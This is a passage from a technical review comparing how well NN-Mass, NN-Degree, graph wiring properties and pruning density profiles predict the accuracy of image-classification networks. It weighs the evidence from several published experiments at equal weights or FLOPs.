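| Fully connected networks, MNIST | 0.85 | 0.19 |
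| DenseNet-type networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Wider DenseNet-type networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| ResNets, ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| MobileNet-v2 networks, ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.74 |

NN-Mass has the higher R² in every row. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows, the networks have the same width but differ in number of weights and FLOPs. Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu tuned learning rates only for the largest networks, so some of the smaller ones may not have reached their best accuracy.

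The figures for parameter count depend heavily on which networks are in the sample. At a fixed width, the parameter count is depth multiplied by weights per layer. In a sample with only one depth, parameter count and NN-Mass would rank the networks in the same order. If depths vary widely, so do parameter counts, and the R² for parameter count falls if the extra layers add little accuracy. The R² of 0.14 is good evidence that depth mattered little within the range tested, but it wouldn't carry over to a sample with a different range of depths. The researchers drew all the samples themselves, from spaces they had designed to vary NN-Mass.

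Some of the fits also use few networks. If a fit had only five points, a measured R² of 0.74 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0 and 0.99, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.74 would mean little.

NN-Mass cannot be used to compare plain networks, which have no skip connections. Their density is zero, so their NN-Mass is zero for any width and depth. AlexNet and VGG-16 both have an NN-Mass of zero, although VGG-16 is 15 points more accurate on ImageNet.

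Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu also used NN-Mass to design smaller networks, by reducing the depth of a large network while keeping its width and NN-Mass about the same. On CIFAR-10, a network with 3.82 million weights came close to the accuracy of one with 11.89 million. On ImageNet, they cut the weights and FLOPs of MobileNet-v2 by 34% to 40% with little loss of accuracy. These examples show that many weights in the larger networks added little accuracy. They are weaker evidence that NN-Mass predicts accuracy, because testing that requires comparing networks with the same number of weights but different NN-Mass.

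### ResNets and Wide-ResNets

For skip connections that add instead of concatenating, Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu adapted the definition. A bottleneck block in a ResNet has three convolutions. The first reduces W₁ channels to W₂, the second keeps W₂ and the third restores W₁. The block has one skip connection, which carries W₁ channels, and there are two other places where it could have had one. This gives

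ρ = W₁ / (2W₁ + W₂)

m = Σ (W₁ + 2W₂)·ρ, summed over blocks.

A Wide-ResNet of this kind has more channels in the middle of each block. The table compares two blocks with W₁ = 256.

| | Ordinary block (W₂ = 64) | Wide block (W₂ = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.444 | 0.400 |
| NN-Mass | 171 | 205 |
| Weights | 69,632 | 212,992 |

The wide block has three times as many weights but only 1.2 times the NN-Mass, so networks of very different sizes can have similar NN-Mass. In the ImageNet experiments, ResNets with 26 to 101 million weights reached similar accuracy.

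The density, however, is the same in every block of the same shape. In a standard ResNet with bottleneck blocks it is 4/9, whether the network has 50 layers or 152. When the density is constant, NN-Mass varies only with the total number of channels, so it is another measure of size. Doubling the number of blocks doubles both NN-Mass and the number of weights, but doubling the width of every block doubles NN-Mass and quadruples the number of weights.

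A later test found less difference between the measures. In the survey by Li, Hoang and colleagues, parameter count, FLOPs, NN-Mass and the training-free scores SNIP and Zen-score all had Spearman correlations above 0.9 with the ImageNet accuracy of ResNets and Wide-ResNets. For networks based on MobileNet-v2, NN-Mass was one of six scores that did slightly better than parameter count and FLOPs. The test isn't independent, because Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu also worked on the survey.

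These results and the earlier R² values can both be right, because a few very large networks with ordinary accuracy can sharply lower the R² for parameter count but change its rank correlation much less. The rank correlations suggest that NN-Mass offers little beyond parameter count for choosing between ResNets.

### Networks with equal weights and FLOPs

Bhardwaj, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Restructurable Activation Networks*, ran the better-controlled comparison. They started from the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny and multiplied its depth and width by different factors to get 800 networks. Fifteen of these fitted one of three budgets, with five networks in each:

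- 21 million weights and 3.3 billion FLOPs
- 28 million weights and 4.5 billion FLOPs
- 50 million weights and 8.5 billion FLOPs

They trained all 15 on ImageNet for 100 epochs. This study therefore fixes the weights, the FLOPs and the length of training.

Across the 15 networks, R² was 0.85 for NN-Mass, 0.75 for FLOPs and 0.73 for parameter count. This is weak evidence that NN-Mass is the better predictor, because with so few networks the 95% interval for its R² is roughly 0.60 to 0.95. The R² for parameter count and FLOPs also comes almost entirely from differences between budgets, so the rankings within each budget are more useful.

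NN-Mass correctly ranked all five networks in the smallest budget, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. Across the three budgets, the only pair it ranked in the wrong order differed by less than 0.1 points of accuracy, which is no more than the usual variation between two training runs.

Every ConvNeXt block has a density of 1/3, so differences in NN-Mass again reflect only the number of channels, not the density of skip connections. At fixed FLOPs, a network can have more channels in total only by being deeper and narrower. For example, cutting the width by 20% allows about 56% more blocks, which raises NN-Mass by 25%. So for ConvNeXt at these FLOP budgets, deeper and narrower networks were more accurate, up to a point where accuracy levelled off.

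Bhardwaj, Ward and colleagues conclude that NN-Mass probably works only between a lower and an upper limit. Radosavovic and colleagues' best RegNets stayed near 20 blocks at every budget, so a rule that always prefers more depth would fail in that family.

*Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence* (2022) also finds that extremes do badly, in this case extreme values of a connection pattern's effective depth or effective width. In the theory behind NN-Mass, by contrast, depth has no effect once width and NN-Mass are fixed. The paper derives bounds on how fast networks with different connection patterns can train, and tests them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also uses effective depth and width to speed up architecture search by discarding unpromising patterns early.

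Bhardwaj, Ward and colleagues offer another explanation for why NN-Mass works in networks that add their skip connections. They prove that NN-Mass is proportional to the number of non-linear units when all blocks have the same shape. A network with X ReLU units divides its possible inputs into at most 2^X regions and computes a linear function within each, so a higher NN-Mass raises the limit on how complicated a function the network can compute.

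A trained network may not come close to this limit. ConvNeXt also uses GELU in place of ReLU. GELU is smooth and creates no linear regions, so the theorem applies to these networks only by analogy. In the same framework, NN-Mass matters less in narrow networks. This fits the original experiments, where the R² for NN-Mass rose with width.

Blocks of equal size can have very different numbers of non-linear units. Bhardwaj, Ward and colleagues compare an ordinary 3×3 convolution with the inverted bottleneck block of MobileNet-v2, which widens the channels sixfold and then narrows them again. When the two have the same number of weights and FLOPs, the inverted bottleneck has more than ten times as many non-linear units. They attribute the higher accuracy of networks built from such blocks to this difference.

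Finally, they trained the network with the highest NN-Mass in each budget for 300 epochs. The largest network reached 83.6% accuracy with 8.45 billion FLOPs, while ConvNeXt-Base was 0.2 points better with 15.4 billion. PyTorch's pre-trained ConvNeXt-Small also reaches 83.6%, with 8.7 billion FLOPs, so a different training recipe may account for as much of the gain in efficiency as the change of shape does.

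The networks also did well in an object detector, which finds and labels objects in an image. Replacing ConvNeXt-Small with one of them cut the detector's FLOPs by 45% and raised its mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure, from 34.4 to 34.7. The network with 4.59 billion FLOPs needs about half as much arithmetic as ConvNeXt-Small, but it ran only 1.38 times as fast on one core of an Arm server processor and was about half a point less accurate.

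### NN-Degree

NN-Mass is designed for comparing networks of the same width. Li, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *FLASH*, proposed NN-Degree to remove this restriction. It is the average degree of each cell, added up over the cells:

g = Σ (w + L/(w·d)),

where L is the number of skip links in the cell. The two example cells above score 16.6 and 17.3. Because the width is part of the score, a wider network gets a higher value even with no skip connections.

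Li, Mandal and colleagues sampled DenseNet-type networks with different widths, depths and numbers of skip connections. They trained 60 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 27 on Tiny ImageNet, five times each, and averaged the results. Accuracy rose with NN-Degree on all three datasets. They didn't plot accuracy against parameter count. Wider networks also have more weights, so some of the trend may be due to parameter count.

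They also fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers a, b and c,

accuracy = 1 / (a + exp(b/g + c)),

to the accuracies of 25 networks. Its typical error was 0.152 percentage points. The same curve fitted to parameter count would have shown how much of this precision comes from NN-Degree.

To search for a network without training any candidates, Li, Mandal and colleagues computed NN-Degree for 20,000 random networks in 0.11 seconds on a CPU and kept the one with the highest value. It had 3.8 million weights and an error of 3.13% on CIFAR-10. TE-NAS, which also uses training-free scores, found a network of the same size with an error of 2.63% but needed 1.2 GPU-hours. The two methods searched different spaces, so the half-point gap in error may not come only from the scores.

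Xu, Shi and Wang (2024) ran an independent test in *NASH*. They needed a training-free score for networks that save energy by replacing some multiplications with additions or bit shifts, which multiply by powers of two. The table gives Kendall's τ between several scores and accuracy, first for ordinary networks and then for these hybrid ones.

| Score | Ordinary networks | Hybrid networks |
|---|---|---|
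| Synflow | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Fisher | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| NN-Degree | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| SNIP | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Zen-score | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Number of linear regions | 0.32 | 0.19 |

On ordinary networks, the scores correlate with accuracy to a similar degree, and NN-Degree falls in the middle. On the hybrid networks, the correlation drops to about zero for scores based on weights and their gradients. Xu and colleagues explain that the layers built from additions have much larger weights and gradients than convolutions do, while the shift layers have rounded weights and inexact gradients. NN-Degree uses only channel counts, so these differences don't affect it. It lost less than most scores in this test, but Peng and colleagues still list poor transfer between types of network among the main weaknesses of training-free scores in 2026.

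The skip-connection term probably had little to do with that. In Xu and colleagues' version, each block contributes its average number of output channels plus the number of skip channels divided by the total number of input channels. An inverted bottleneck with 64 channels that widens to 384 averages 277 output channels, and its skip connection adds 64/832, or 0.08. The score therefore ranks these networks almost entirely by width, summed over the blocks. Parameter count also rises with width, but their comparison doesn't include it.

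## Wiring patterns compared at equal FLOPs

NN-Mass and NN-Degree count a network's channels and skip links but don't reflect which parts the links join. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) trained thousands of networks with almost the same FLOPs and different wiring to test whether the pattern of links matters by itself.

### Relational graphs

You et al. describe the wiring inside a layer as a relational graph, in which each node is a group of the layer's neurons or channels. With 64 nodes, for example, a layer of 512 neurons has 8 neurons per node. An edge between two nodes means that each passes its values to the other in the next layer. Every node also passes its values to itself. Each layer is one round of this exchange, and all rounds use the same graph.

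If xⱼ holds the values of node j, the new values of node i are

σ( Σ Wᵢⱼ·xⱼ ), summed over i itself and the nodes linked to i,

where Wᵢⱼ is a block of weights and σ is a non-linear unit such as ReLU. The layers share the pattern of links but have separate weights. An ordinary fully connected layer corresponds to the complete graph, in which every node links to every other. In a convolutional network, Wᵢⱼ is a set of kernels. GRAF's path features describe the route through a cell's operations, whereas a relational graph describes the connections inside each operation.

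Jiaxuan You and colleagues focus on two measures from network science. A node's clustering coefficient is the number of links among its neighbours divided by the number possible, and the graph's is the average over all nodes. The average path length is the smallest number of links between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

In a ring of six nodes, a node's two neighbours are not linked to each other, so the clustering coefficient is 0. The other five nodes are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 links away, so the average path length is 9/5, or 1.8. If each node also links to the nodes two steps away, it has four neighbours. Four of the six possible links among those neighbours exist, so the clustering coefficient rises to 0.67. Four nodes are now one link away and one is two links away, so the average path length falls to 6/5, or 1.2.

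| Six-node graph | Clustering | Path length | Share of weights kept | Width at equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0 | 1.8 | 50% | 141 |
| Ring with second neighbours | 0.67 | 1.2 | 83% | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 |

The last two columns apply to a hidden layer, and the share of weights includes each node's link to itself. A sparse graph leaves out some blocks of weights, so its network can be wider for the same FLOPs. Information takes more layers to spread when the path length is longer. In the ring, a node's values take three layers to reach the opposite node.

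### The best region on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To get a wide variety of graphs, Jiaxuan You and colleagues started with rings in which each node links to its nearest neighbours, then moved some links to random places. They generated 2.7 million graphs with 64 nodes and kept 3,942 that cover the possible combinations of clustering and path length.

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You et al., 2020) turned each graph into a 5-layer multilayer perceptron for CIFAR-10 and adjusted its width to bring its FLOPs within 0.5% of the baseline's. The baseline was a network built from a complete graph, with 512 neurons per layer. In a multilayer perceptron, matching FLOPs also matches the number of weights. All the networks were trained for 200 epochs with the same recipe, and the results are averages over five seeds.

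The best networks had clustering coefficients between 0.10 and 0.50 and path lengths between 1.82 and 2.75. When You and colleagues held one measure within a narrow range, error followed a rough U-shape as the other varied. They found these ranges by dividing the graphs into 52 bins and keeping every bin that was not significantly worse than the best one, so the borders depend partly on how noisy the results are.

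The best graph had an error of 32.05%, against 33.34% for the fully connected network. This is a gap of 1.3 points, though the text gives 1.4. Picking the best of 3,942 graphs favours those that did well by chance, so the average over a region is more reliable. Graphs with clustering of 0.43 to 0.50 and path lengths of 1.82 to 2.28 had an average error of 32.50%, a gain of 0.8 points over the fully connected network. All these errors are far higher than those of the ResNets that Radosavovic and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

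Jiaxuan You and colleagues also tested 52 of the graphs on ImageNet, in ResNet-34, ResNet-50, a ResNet-34 with separable convolutions and a plain 8-layer convolutional network. They tested 48 smaller graphs in EfficientNet-B0 because one of its layers has only 16 channels. The best graphs beat the fully connected versions by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points in top-1 accuracy.

These comparisons fix FLOPs and the training recipe but not the number of links. In a 64-node ring, the path length is 1.82 or more only if each node links to at most about 25 of the other 63, and moving links to random places shortens the paths. Every graph in the best region is therefore sparse, and its network is wider than the baseline. Some of the gain may come from having fewer links and greater width, whatever the pattern of links. Consistent with that, error is also U-shaped in the average number of links per node.

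Networks with equal FLOPs also ran at different speeds. You et al. stored the full weight matrices and masked the missing links, so the sparsest networks took about twice as long to run as the baseline.

### How well the region carries over

The best regions for the different architectures overlap at clustering of 0.43 to 0.50 and path lengths of 1.82 to 2.28. (The paper calls this the union of the regions, but it is narrower than the region for the fully connected network, so it must be the overlap.) Across the 52 bins, the fully connected network's results on CIFAR-10 had a Pearson correlation of 0.658 with ResNet-34's results on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 experiment, which takes less compute, therefore accounts for about 43% of the variation in the ImageNet results. This makes it useful for narrowing a search but not for picking a particular graph.

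Smaller or shorter experiments showed almost the same pattern as full ones. On CIFAR-10, the map of results from 52 graphs had a correlation of 0.90 with the map from all 3,942. For ResNet-34, the errors after 3 epochs had a correlation of 0.93 with those after 100.

The pattern failed in several tests that You and colleagues describe in their appendix:

- With 3 layers instead of 5, the fully connected network reversed the ranking of graphs. With 7 layers, the ranking stayed about the same.
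- With 11 layers, they could find no best region on CIFAR-10.
- In an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the complete graph beat most sparse graphs. After they cut the width from 64 channels to 16, sparse graphs won again.

The 3-layer network has only one round of exchange between its input and output layers, which may not be enough for sparsely linked nodes to share information. For the convolutional network, You and colleagues suggest that wiring matters less when the task is easy for the network, because a dense network can then learn a good pattern by itself. They found some support for this in a dense network whose strongest weights formed a graph closer to the best region after training than before.

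To predict accuracy from clustering and path length, one would therefore need to know in advance whether the task is hard for a network of a given size and depth.

You et al. also point out that brain networks lie close to the best region. Networks whose relational graphs used the wiring of a cat's cortex and a macaque's cortex had errors of 33.01% and 32.77%, respectively. Both beat the complete graph, but neither did as well as the average graph in the region common to all architectures.

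*A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers* (2022) extended the idea to transformers. It compared 21 published models and found the best accuracy at clustering of 0.839 to 0.842 and path lengths of 1.256 to 1.307. It defines the graphs differently, so these ranges can't confirm or contradict the earlier ones. The models also differ in size, and the U-shaped relation appeared on only two of the three datasets.

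### Random wiring between layers

Before the work on relational graphs, *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) tested wiring on a larger scale, where each node is a whole convolution and each edge carries its output to another convolution. Nodes add their inputs instead of concatenating them, so extra edges need almost no extra weights or computation. FLOPs typically varied by about 2% between networks.

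Xie and colleagues generated 32-node graphs with three classic random methods and trained five networks on ImageNet for each setting of those methods, all with about 580 million FLOPs. Average accuracy ranged from 70.7% for the worst setting to 73.8% for the best. Networks from the same setting usually had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.2 to 0.4 points, only slightly more than the 0.1 to 0.2 from training a single ResNet-50 repeatedly. Accuracy therefore depended much more on the general style of wiring than on the exact links.

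The worst setting produces graphs with 31 links, the fewest that can connect 32 nodes. Several settings of all three methods came within a point of the best, so the experiment supports avoiding very sparse wiring more strongly than it supports any one pattern. The ranking of the settings hardly changed when Xie and colleagues replaced the convolutions with other operations, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between the results.

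With about 4 billion FLOPs, the best setting averaged 79.0%, against 77.1% for ResNet-50. This comparison is less well controlled because the random networks had 31.9 million weights, about a quarter more than ResNet-50, and Xie and colleagues trained them with extra regularisation, including the random removal of edges.

### No single measure finds the best networks

Janik and Nowak (2020), in *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*, used a similar design to look for graph properties that predict accuracy. The graphs came from random generators and brain scans. They trained 1,020 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe and set the number of channels so that each had about 853,000 weights, but did not match FLOPs.

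No single one of the 54 graph features could identify the best networks. Neither depth, measured as the longest path, nor width predicted accuracy. Several features could identify the worst networks, which tended to be long chains with few links, and a pure chain did worst.

Janik and Nowak then designed their own measure, which selects graphs that are stretched out in one direction when drawn on a plane and have no bottleneck (a link whose removal would split the graph in two). Such graphs have many local links but a clear overall order from input to output. The selected graphs made up 68% of the 50 best networks, 17% of the other 970 and none of the 50 worst. About 17% of the selected graphs were among the best 50, compared with 2% of the rest. Janik and Nowak chose the cut-off by looking at the same results, so the measure needs testing on new graphs.

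The measure also misses good networks. Some graphs based on brain scans performed well without being stretched out, while others with similar features did much worse.

Wiring individual neurons gives a similar result. *Beyond Multilayer Perceptrons* (Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) compared networks wired as random graphs with an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Every network had 128 neurons and 732 weights, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for each type. The task was to classify points on a curved surface divided into segments, and more segments made it harder.

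On the hardest versions, the random graphs were always more accurate than the ordinary network. But the ordinary network had only one hidden layer, while a random graph can have long paths from input to output. The experiment included no ordinary network with several hidden layers, so the advantage could come from depth, irregular wiring or both. The accuracy of the random graphs didn't differ significantly between generators, and none of 27 graph attributes explained it. On six small real-world datasets, the differences in accuracy were mostly within the variation between runs.

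Combining several graph properties predicts a network's error better than using any one alone. *Network Graph Based Neural Architecture Search* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) returned to 5-layer relational-graph networks with roughly equal FLOPs on CIFAR-10. It used 19,724 graphs and fitted a linear formula to the networks' errors, adding one graph property at a time. With ten properties, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual error reached 0.93 on held-out graphs.

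The ten properties include clustering and several that rise with the number of links, so the formula probably reflects density as well as arrangement. Huang and colleagues made many of the graphs by rewiring others, and a random split can put closely related graphs in both the training and the test set, which would raise the correlation. They also tested the formula by rewiring a graph step by step to lower or raise its predicted error, and the actual errors broadly followed the predictions. Average path length could replace the first property chosen, average eccentricity (the distance from a node to its farthest node), with almost no loss.

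Graph properties do no better at predicting resistance to images altered to fool a network. Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021), in *Correlation Analysis between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, found only weak correlations. Networks with denser graphs tended to be less robust, as did those with longer paths.

### Communities and depth

Many real networks contain communities, which are groups of nodes with more links inside the group than outside it. Arya and Lee (2026), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, added them to relational graphs. They divided 128 nodes into one to eight communities and trained 5-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. A mixing parameter μ sets the share of each node's links that go to other communities. With c equal communities, the usual measure of community structure, modularity, is about

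(1 − μ) − 1/c.

With four communities, random wiring puts three quarters of a node's links outside its own community. At μ = 0.75 the modularity is therefore zero, and the network has no community structure.

Arya and Lee conclude that densely linked communities help a network of moderate depth. Their comparison with full connection isn't at equal FLOPs, because they kept the width the same and the sparse networks therefore have far fewer weights. A graph with three links per node keeps only about 3% of the weights in the hidden layers. Such networks still have lower error than the complete graph (33.28%), which is good evidence that parameter count is a misleading predictor here. Arya and Lee attribute part of the gain to less overfitting.

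The evidence for communities themselves is weaker. Among graphs in which a few nodes have many links, the best improved on full connection by 3.0% without communities and by 3.3% with them, and the average gain was 1.3% either way. The largest gain, 5.3%, came from communities with random links inside them. (The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points.)

Changing μ gives a fairer test because, according to Arya and Lee, it moves links without changing their expected number. Error fell as μ rose and the communities became more mixed. With eight communities, the Spearman correlation between μ and error was −0.87 for graphs with highly connected nodes and −0.91 for random graphs. The best networks had modularity near or below zero. Boccato and colleagues also tested graphs with four and eight communities, at 128 neurons and about 732 weights, and found no significant differences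 in accuracy.

At eight layers the advantage reversed, and every graph with communities that Arya and Lee tested did worse than full connection. They suggest the cause is over-smoothing, in which repeated exchanges make the nodes' values increasingly alike, but they didn't measure it. The size of the reversal is also uncertain. The baseline for the 8-layer networks has an error of 33.28%, the same as the dense 5-layer network's. If that baseline is the 5-layer result, some of the loss may come from the added depth rather than the wiring, since these networks have no skip connections to help them train.

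Arya and Lee describe the reversal as reproducing a failure that You and colleagues reported at eight layers. But that failure was in a convolutional network, and it disappeared when the network was narrower. The reversal is more similar to the result for the 11-layer fully connected network, which had no best region.

### Cycles in small recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the neurons update one another repeatedly through the same weights. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, could test every possible wiring because their networks were tiny. Four neurons have 12 possible connections if none connects to itself, which gives 4,096 possible wirings.

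Talpir and Schneidman trained each network on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits, which assign a 0 or 1 to each of the 16 possible inputs, with ten random starts per function. They scored each network by the share of functions it learned perfectly.

Networks with more connections generally performed better, but performance varied widely among networks with the same number, and some sparse networks beat denser ones. Talpir and Schneidman trained a small predictor on half the networks and tested it on the rest. The number of connections alone gave poor predictions. Adding the number of 2-cycles (two neurons connected in both directions) and 3-cycles (three neurons connected in a loop) made the predictions nearly as good as those from the complete wiring diagram.

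The design of the experiment explains much of this. Each network updates its neurons three times before giving an answer, and a neuron can't keep its own value between updates. An input can therefore affect the answer only through a route of exactly three connections. Three neurons without a cycle have no such route, so they can compute only the two constant functions. Four neurons without a cycle have at most one such route, so the answer can depend on at most one of the four inputs. A 2-cycle or 3-cycle provides routes of any length because a signal can travel around it repeatedly.

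Talpir and Schneidman offer a similar explanation, that cycles act as short-term memory. Performance improved noticeably when they let neurons in three-neuron networks connect to themselves. The relational graphs in You et al. include these self-connections by default, so cycle counts may matter less there.

Talpir and Schneidman compared wiring patterns at equal density in larger networks, with 10 to 100 neurons and 5% to 25% of the possible connections. They fed the input to ten neurons in each network, trained the networks on random functions of ten bits, and measured the share of inputs answered correctly. Networks with random connections did better than networks without cycles. Adding 3-cycles at the same density improved accuracy further, except in networks with at least 80 neurons and 15% of the possible connections, which already have many 3-cycles. Accuracy also rose with the number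 of neurons and connections, so size remained a useful predictor.

They also built networks without 3-cycles in which signals could still reach many neurons within three steps, and these did poorly. This control counts routes of up to three connections, but only routes of exactly three affect the answer, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of cycles from the effect of information spreading.

Talpir and Schneidman trained every network on all possible inputs, so their scores measure which functions a wiring can represent and learn. Accuracy on new images also depends on how well a network generalises.

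## Sparse networks with the same number of weights

Pruning removes individual weights from a network, whereas the relational graphs above leave out whole blocks of weights between groups of channels. Researchers can apply several pruning methods to the same network and keep the same number of weights each time. The pruned networks then have the same layers, widths, parameter count and training recipe, and differ only in which weights remain. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 95% sparsity keeps 5% of its weights.

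### How pruning methods share out the weights

Methods that prune before training choose which weights of an untrained network to keep and then train only those. Several of them score every weight and remove the ones with the lowest scores:

- SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of removing it.
- GraSP tries to keep the weights that the network needs for strong gradients at the start of training.
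- Synflow, which also serves as a training-free score for whole networks, removes the weights that contribute least to the paths from input to output.
- ProsPR extends SNIP with gradients from the first few training steps.
- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.

Other methods fix how many weights each layer keeps and then choose which ones at random. Uniform pruning keeps the same fraction of weights in every layer. ER, named after the Erdős–Rényi random graph, keeps a number proportional to the layer's inputs plus its outputs. ERK adds the kernel's width and height to that sum.

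A layer's density is the share of its weights that remain after pruning, and the layerwise density profile is the set of densities across all layers. Suppose a network has one layer of 10,000 weights (100 inputs and 100 outputs) and another of 1,000,000 (1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs), and pruning cuts the total to 50,500. Uniform pruning keeps 500 and 50,000, a density of 5% in both layers. A method that keeps a larger share of the small layer might keep 5,000 and 45,500, densities of 50% and 4.6%. ER gives a similar split, about 4,600 and 45,900.

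Networks pruned to the same number of weights can differ in FLOPs, depending on which layers keep the weights. In a simplified ResNet-20 with six identical layers in each of its three stages, ERK at 90% sparsity keeps about 33%, 15% and 7% of the weights in the first, second and third stages. The resulting network needs about 1.8 times as many multiply-adds as a uniformly pruned one. The comparisons below therefore fix the starting network, the number of weights and the recipe, but not the amount of computation.

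### Accuracy at equal weight counts

In *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations*, Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues (2023) applied seven methods to four convolutional networks at five sparsities. They trained each combination three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of Tiny ImageNet with smaller images, which gave 1,260 networks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 95% sparsity. Conv-6 is a smaller network similar to VGG-16, with six convolutional layers.

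| | Conv-6 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | Wide-ResNet-28-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights kept (approximate) | 115,000 | 13,500 | 23,000 | 70,000 |
| SNIP | 56.7 | 41.9 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| GraSP | 59.6 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 64.2 |
| Synflow | 60.5 | 38.2 | 44.0 | 60.5 |
| ProsPR | 59.6 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 61.5 |
| Uniform | 54.8 | 39.1 | 46.1 | 62.7 |
| ER | 55.6 | 47.2 | 53.6 | 64.1 |
| ERK | 56.0 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 64.7 |
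| Before pruning | 68.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 74.2 |

These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest and are well below those of the pretrained networks in Shahriar's tests, but the differences within each column are still informative. In ResNet-32, the best and worst methods are 18.4 points apart with the same number of weights. At 60% sparsity the gap is 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the network, so the choice of which weights to keep matters most when few remain.

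No method is best on every network. Synflow does best on Conv-6 but second worst on ResNet-32, and the Spearman correlation between the methods' accuracies on these two networks is about −0.5. This may be partly because Conv-6's first fully connected layer holds nearly half of the network's weights. That layer also has over 4,000 inputs, so ER gives it about 64% of the weights left after pruning.

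The starting network can affect accuracy more than the pruning method does. ResNet-20 at 60% sparsity has about 108,000 weights, slightly fewer than Conv-6 at 95%. But ResNet-20 reaches 63.1% to 65.4% accuracy, depending on the pruning method, while Conv-6 reaches 54.8% to 60.5%.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tests SNIP and GraSP on a ResNet-50 that reaches 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without pruning. With 80% of the weights removed, SNIP gave 71.2% and GraSP 71.0%. With 90% removed, SNIP gave 65.7% and GraSP 67.0%. At 80% sparsity the network has about 5 million weights, more than PyTorch's MobileNetV2, which is slightly more accurate. The training recipes differ, but pruning a large network before training is evidently not a reliable way to get a good small one.

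### Shuffling the weights inside each layer

A difference between two pruned networks could come from their density profiles or from the exact connections they keep. Shuffling separates these two causes by changing the connections while keeping the profile. In the example above, it would pick 5,000 new random positions in the small layer and 45,500 in the large one.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) shuffled the connections in networks pruned with SNIP, GraSP and the lottery ticket method. The lottery ticket method trains the full network, removes its smallest weights and resets the rest to their starting values. Shuffling didn't lower accuracy for any of the three methods. Using random labels and scrambled images to choose which weights to keep didn't lower it either, as long as the networks were then trained on the real data.

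Frankle and colleagues independently ran the same kind of test on SNIP, GraSP, Synflow and magnitude pruning, with ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and a few runs on ImageNet. Accuracy stayed the same or improved after shuffling, and it stayed the same when they drew new starting values for the remaining weights. With GraSP, accuracy was the same even when they removed the weights it rated most important. The useful information these methods extract from an untrained network appears to be the density of each layer.

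In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) looked for an explanation in the remaining weights and found that the distribution of their values in each layer hardly changes after shuffling or drawing new values.

If density is what counts, a simple rule for each layer should work as well as a score. Su and colleagues tried one for ResNets, in which layer l of L keeps a share of its weights proportional to

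(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1).

In a 10-layer network this gives 110 for the first layer and 2 for the last, before scaling to the budget. They set the final fully connected layer separately, at 30%, and chose the weights within each layer at random. The table compares this rule with the other methods on a double-width ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100.

| Sparsity | SNIP | GraSP | Lottery ticket | Random weights, fixed rule |
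|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69.97 | 70.12 | 69.63 | 69.70 |
| 95% | 64.81 | 67.05 | 66.48 | 66.82 |
| 98% | 47.97 | 59.25 | 60.22 | 60.11 |

The rule needs no data and comes within about half a point of the best method at every sparsity. SNIP's accuracy collapses at 98% sparsity, probably because it leaves some layers with very few weights.

However, networks with different profiles can reach similar accuracy. On ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues found that Synflow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP more than 60%, yet the best and worst methods were less than 1 point apart in accuracy. A profile is therefore more useful for ruling out bad networks than for ranking good ones.

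### When the exact connections matter

Shuffling lowers accuracy when the pruning method is applied to a trained network. Frankle and colleagues removed the smallest weights of a ResNet-20 after training, then retrained it. The network kept its full accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% if they shuffled the positions of the remaining weights. SNIP and magnitude pruning also became sensitive to shuffling when applied partway through training. Su and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about trained networks, but their shuffling test for those networks moves weight values and leaves the connections in place, so it provides less evidence about wiring.

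Recent work has found sparse networks whose exact connections matter earlier in training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) introduced a search for good sparse networks at or near the start of training. On CIFAR-10, these networks were clearly more accurate than their shuffled versions, especially at high sparsity, although their density profiles resemble those of other methods. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), which studies networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single values, found a smaller difference, with shuffled ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks about as accurate as the originals.

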